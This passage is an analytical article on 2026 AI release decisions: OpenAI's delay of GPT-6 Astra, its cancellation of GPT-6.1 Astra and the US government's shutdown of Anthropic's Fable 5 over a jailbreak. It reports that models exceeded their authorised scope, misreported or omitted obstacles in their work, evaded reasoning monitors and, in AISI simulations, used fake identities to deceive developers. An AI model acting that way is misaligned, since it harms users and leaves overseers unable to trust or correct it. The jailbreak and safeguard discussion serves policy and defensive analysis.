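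The breach affected Astra's schedule, although Astra played no part in it. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. At a security conference in early August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

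On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might have the highest level of hacking capability and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. The two-week pause was over by 18 August, but OpenAI was still holding back many Astra and cybersecurity projects that didn't yet meet the new security standard. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It restarted that run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

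Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay was, because the company hadn't announced a release date. Astra came out 56 days after the broad release of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI kept to its usual pace despite the delay.

By launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the highest level. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were strong enough both to stop attackers from misusing Astra and to stop the model from attacking something without being asked.

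OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, about one in twelve, so catching them would depend on the classifiers and monitoring.

To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the benchmark it had been running during the breach and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear how close to zero Astra's true rate is. With 100 runs, it could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and with 1,000, as high as 0.3%.

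These comparisons don't measure what the delay achieved, because OpenAI compared the released Astra with an older model rather than with the Astra it had on 7 August. OpenAI also credits long-running alignment work, some of it from pretraining, and much of that work must have come before the delay. The clearest gains from the extra weeks are stronger security around training and time to build and test new safeguards.

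OpenAI's test did not reveal the unauthorised attacks that UK AISI reported on 28 September. In AISI's simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain about this and also attacked targets it had described as real. A delay gives a company time to fix known faults, but its leaders can still approve a model with faults that its tests don't cover.

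### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and the other of whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are more dangerous together, because a user who is told that an agent deleted files without permission can restore them, but one who isn't told may not notice until the backups have expired.

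The public explanation came through the press. OpenAI's list of recent safety documents, *Deployment safety*, includes an addendum for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra but no card for GPT-6.1 Astra. The laws that require developers to publish a report at release don't require one for a model they never release. But other developers would learn more from a card for a failed model than from another card for a successful one, particularly if it explained which training change had made the model less honest. Publishing the results would also let outsiders check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to its next model.

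OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra as its strongest model and released 6.1 versions of the smaller Sol and Terra, which appear beside Astra in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The company said it would use the cancelled model's base for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI therefore lost a product and some of its post-training work, but probably not the expensive pretraining.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

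OpenAI had therefore cancelled one model partly for dishonest reporting, then released another that also reported less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. The decisions may still be consistent, because GPT-6.2 Astra had no similar overall decline in tests of agentic work, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, though, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was better or OpenAI had become more tolerant. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks even the unchanged results mean that developers are losing ground.

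Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. He argues that a private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and that a rival may be less careful. He also criticises OpenAI's failures to contain its models and its apparent delay of several weeks in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. His objection is strong, because OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra without many people knowing how its tests compared with the company's internal standard. But three months earlier, the US government had decided that a model was too dangerous to stay on sale, and its handling of that case shows how badly government decisions can go without agreed rules.

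### Fable 5 from launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June after extensive red-teaming. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned launch several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). The model was available for just over three days.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
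|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general customers and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| By Thursday 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |
| Friday 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
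| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| Tuesday 16 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5's return for a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own products, with the clouds to follow |

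*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned what his researchers had found, and the officials suggested he speak to Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

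Amazon had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. As one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of Fable 5, it stood to lose money from a shutdown, although it also sells competing models. Its researchers tested the model, found a weakness and told Anthropic, as a customer would want a cloud provider to do. But a developer usually gets time to fix a flaw before the finder takes it further, and Anthropic had at most two days before Amazon's chief executive was discussing the problem with the Treasury Secretary.

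The order barred Anthropic from making the models available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national in the United States, without government approval. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as exporting it. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

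### Why the government acted

Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which has the same weights. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of discussion. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, because talks began early on Friday and the deadline came that afternoon.

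Nolan also describes a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion in their conversations. The rush is easier to understand if the suspicion was well founded, but if officials never mentioned it to Anthropic, the company had no chance to search its records for the group.

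The government had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report described by Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, though Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

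Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the legal basis of the order "very shaky", because the powers it relies on were not designed for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic still had to act before any court could rule, because officials had threatened criminal and civil penalties in their letter. It complied but argued publicly that officials had set an impossible standard, since developers could hardly launch new models if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

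### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested on this task could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

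This is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named models from other companies, so its rivals and the government could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was disproportionate to the findings.

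The safeguards failed to block requests they were supposed to block, so the comparison doesn't show that they worked properly. Anthropic says it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got only requests within this margin past the classifiers, and none of the dangerous ones. Officials couldn't easily confirm this in an afternoon. Such a weakness might be harmless, or it might be the first step towards a serious attack.

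CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The department might have chosen a milder response if it had consulted CAISI before imposing the controls.

Anthropic trained the new classifier with the government's help. It didn't publish how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, but even a small increase can affect many users. Suppose customers send a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the bypass, and the new classifier flags an extra 0.5% of the others. With its 99% success rate, it would stop about 99 attempts and wrongly divert about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each attempt stopped. If weaker models can do the same thing, customers would have these harmless requests diverted for very little extra safety.

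The shutdown lasted 18 full days, about five times as long as Fable 5 had been on sale. Anthropic could still sell its older models, so it lost only part of its revenue. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the risk of another shutdown as an obstacle to the company's planned share sale.

### How a withdrawal works

A developer can withdraw its own model at any time. A cloud provider can stop serving it, but only to its own customers. The US government used export controls to force a withdrawal, and the European Commission can require one under the AI Act. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July after the Hugging Face breach, would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

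| Stage | What happened with Fable 5 | What to settle before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A government letter took effect immediately on a Friday evening | Who can act on an order outside office hours |
| Scope | The ban covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone | Whether accounts can be separated by country or nationality |
| Clouds | Customers lost access on every cloud | Whom to contact at each provider, and how fast it must act |
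| Fallback | Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available | Which substitute the customer has already tested |
| Return | The government lifted its controls after Anthropic built a new classifier | What evidence would end a suspension |

Users lost access more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic was still talking to officials during that time, so the delay is a poor measure of how fast a technical shutdown can be. Rehearsing a shutdown on each cloud would give a better measure.

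Customers have to find every place where they use the model, which can be difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to affected businesses, recommends checking model names, aliases and routing rules in both live and test systems. An alias such as "latest" may have switched a business to the new model without anyone there choosing it. A sales tool or coding program from another supplier may also send requests to the model through that supplier's own cloud account. The firm advises customers to check whether such a supplier could keep using a suspended model, and to record when they themselves stopped using it and what replaced it.

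Switching to an older model keeps a service running, but the results may be worse. Suppose a job has five steps and the new model gets each one right 98% of the time. It completes the whole job correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If the older model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes only 59% of jobs correctly (0.9⁵). Customers who need a dependable fallback should run their real tasks on the substitute before they need it. They may also need to check that their contracts and industry rules allow the switch.

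### Four criteria for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic published its four proposed criteria for a shared severity scale when it brought Fable 5 back. The last column below is a rough reading of public accounts of Amazon's finding, not an official score.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, based on Anthropic's comparison |
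| Breadth | It works for narrow targets only | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online | Unclear, though Anthropic called it relatively simple |

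Anthropic hasn't yet explained how to combine the four scores, and the method could change a jailbreak's overall rating. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 5 for ease of attack and 4 for ease of discovery. The average is 2.75, near the middle of the scale. But if attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak, it hardly matters how easily they can use it. A better rule would cap the overall rating at the capability gain score, so this jailbreak would rate 1.

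The companies also have to agree on who does the scoring. A developer has a reason to play down its own weaknesses, and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate them. CAISI could check the scores for the most serious cases if it could do so within hours. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the worst class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI says it, too, is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

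### Whether longer testing or a shared standard would have helped

Longer testing might have found this bypass, especially if Amazon's researchers had been able to attack the public version before launch. Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the release. A new team therefore probably added more than another week of testing by the same people would have.

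But finding this one bypass might not have prevented a suspension. As in the model of how testers discover flaws, removing one weakness can leave many others. Suppose Fable 5 had 20 minor bypasses at launch, and each had a 10% chance of reaching officials in the first week. The chance that at least one would reach them is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If longer testing had removed half of them, the chance would still be 65%. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so no realistic amount of testing can protect a launch from suspension if the government may suspend a model over any bypass.

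Anthropic's testers could also have found the bypass and decided not to fix it. The company considered the behaviour borderline and mostly useful for defence, so it might have prioritised more urgent work. The model would then have launched with the same weakness, and the same disagreement could have followed.

A shared standard addresses that disagreement more directly. Anthropic and the government were arguing about the same finding but had no agreed way to decide whether it called for a routine fix or an immediate shutdown. Under the proposed criteria, testers would first have tried the same requests on weaker models, which they can do quickly. An agreed scale could also set a response for each level of severity. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might get several days to update its classifier. For a more serious one, it could send all security-related requests to an older model while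 everyone else kept using the new one. That would have frustrated people who defend software, but a hospital using Fable 5 for paperwork would have kept its service.

The standard would have worked only if the government had also accepted it. Even a low score might not have satisfied officials in June, when some already wanted export controls and distrusted Anthropic's handling of its partner list. But they would have had to give a reason other than the jailbreak, and Anthropic could then have addressed that concern, for example by cutting off a suspicious customer instead of everyone.
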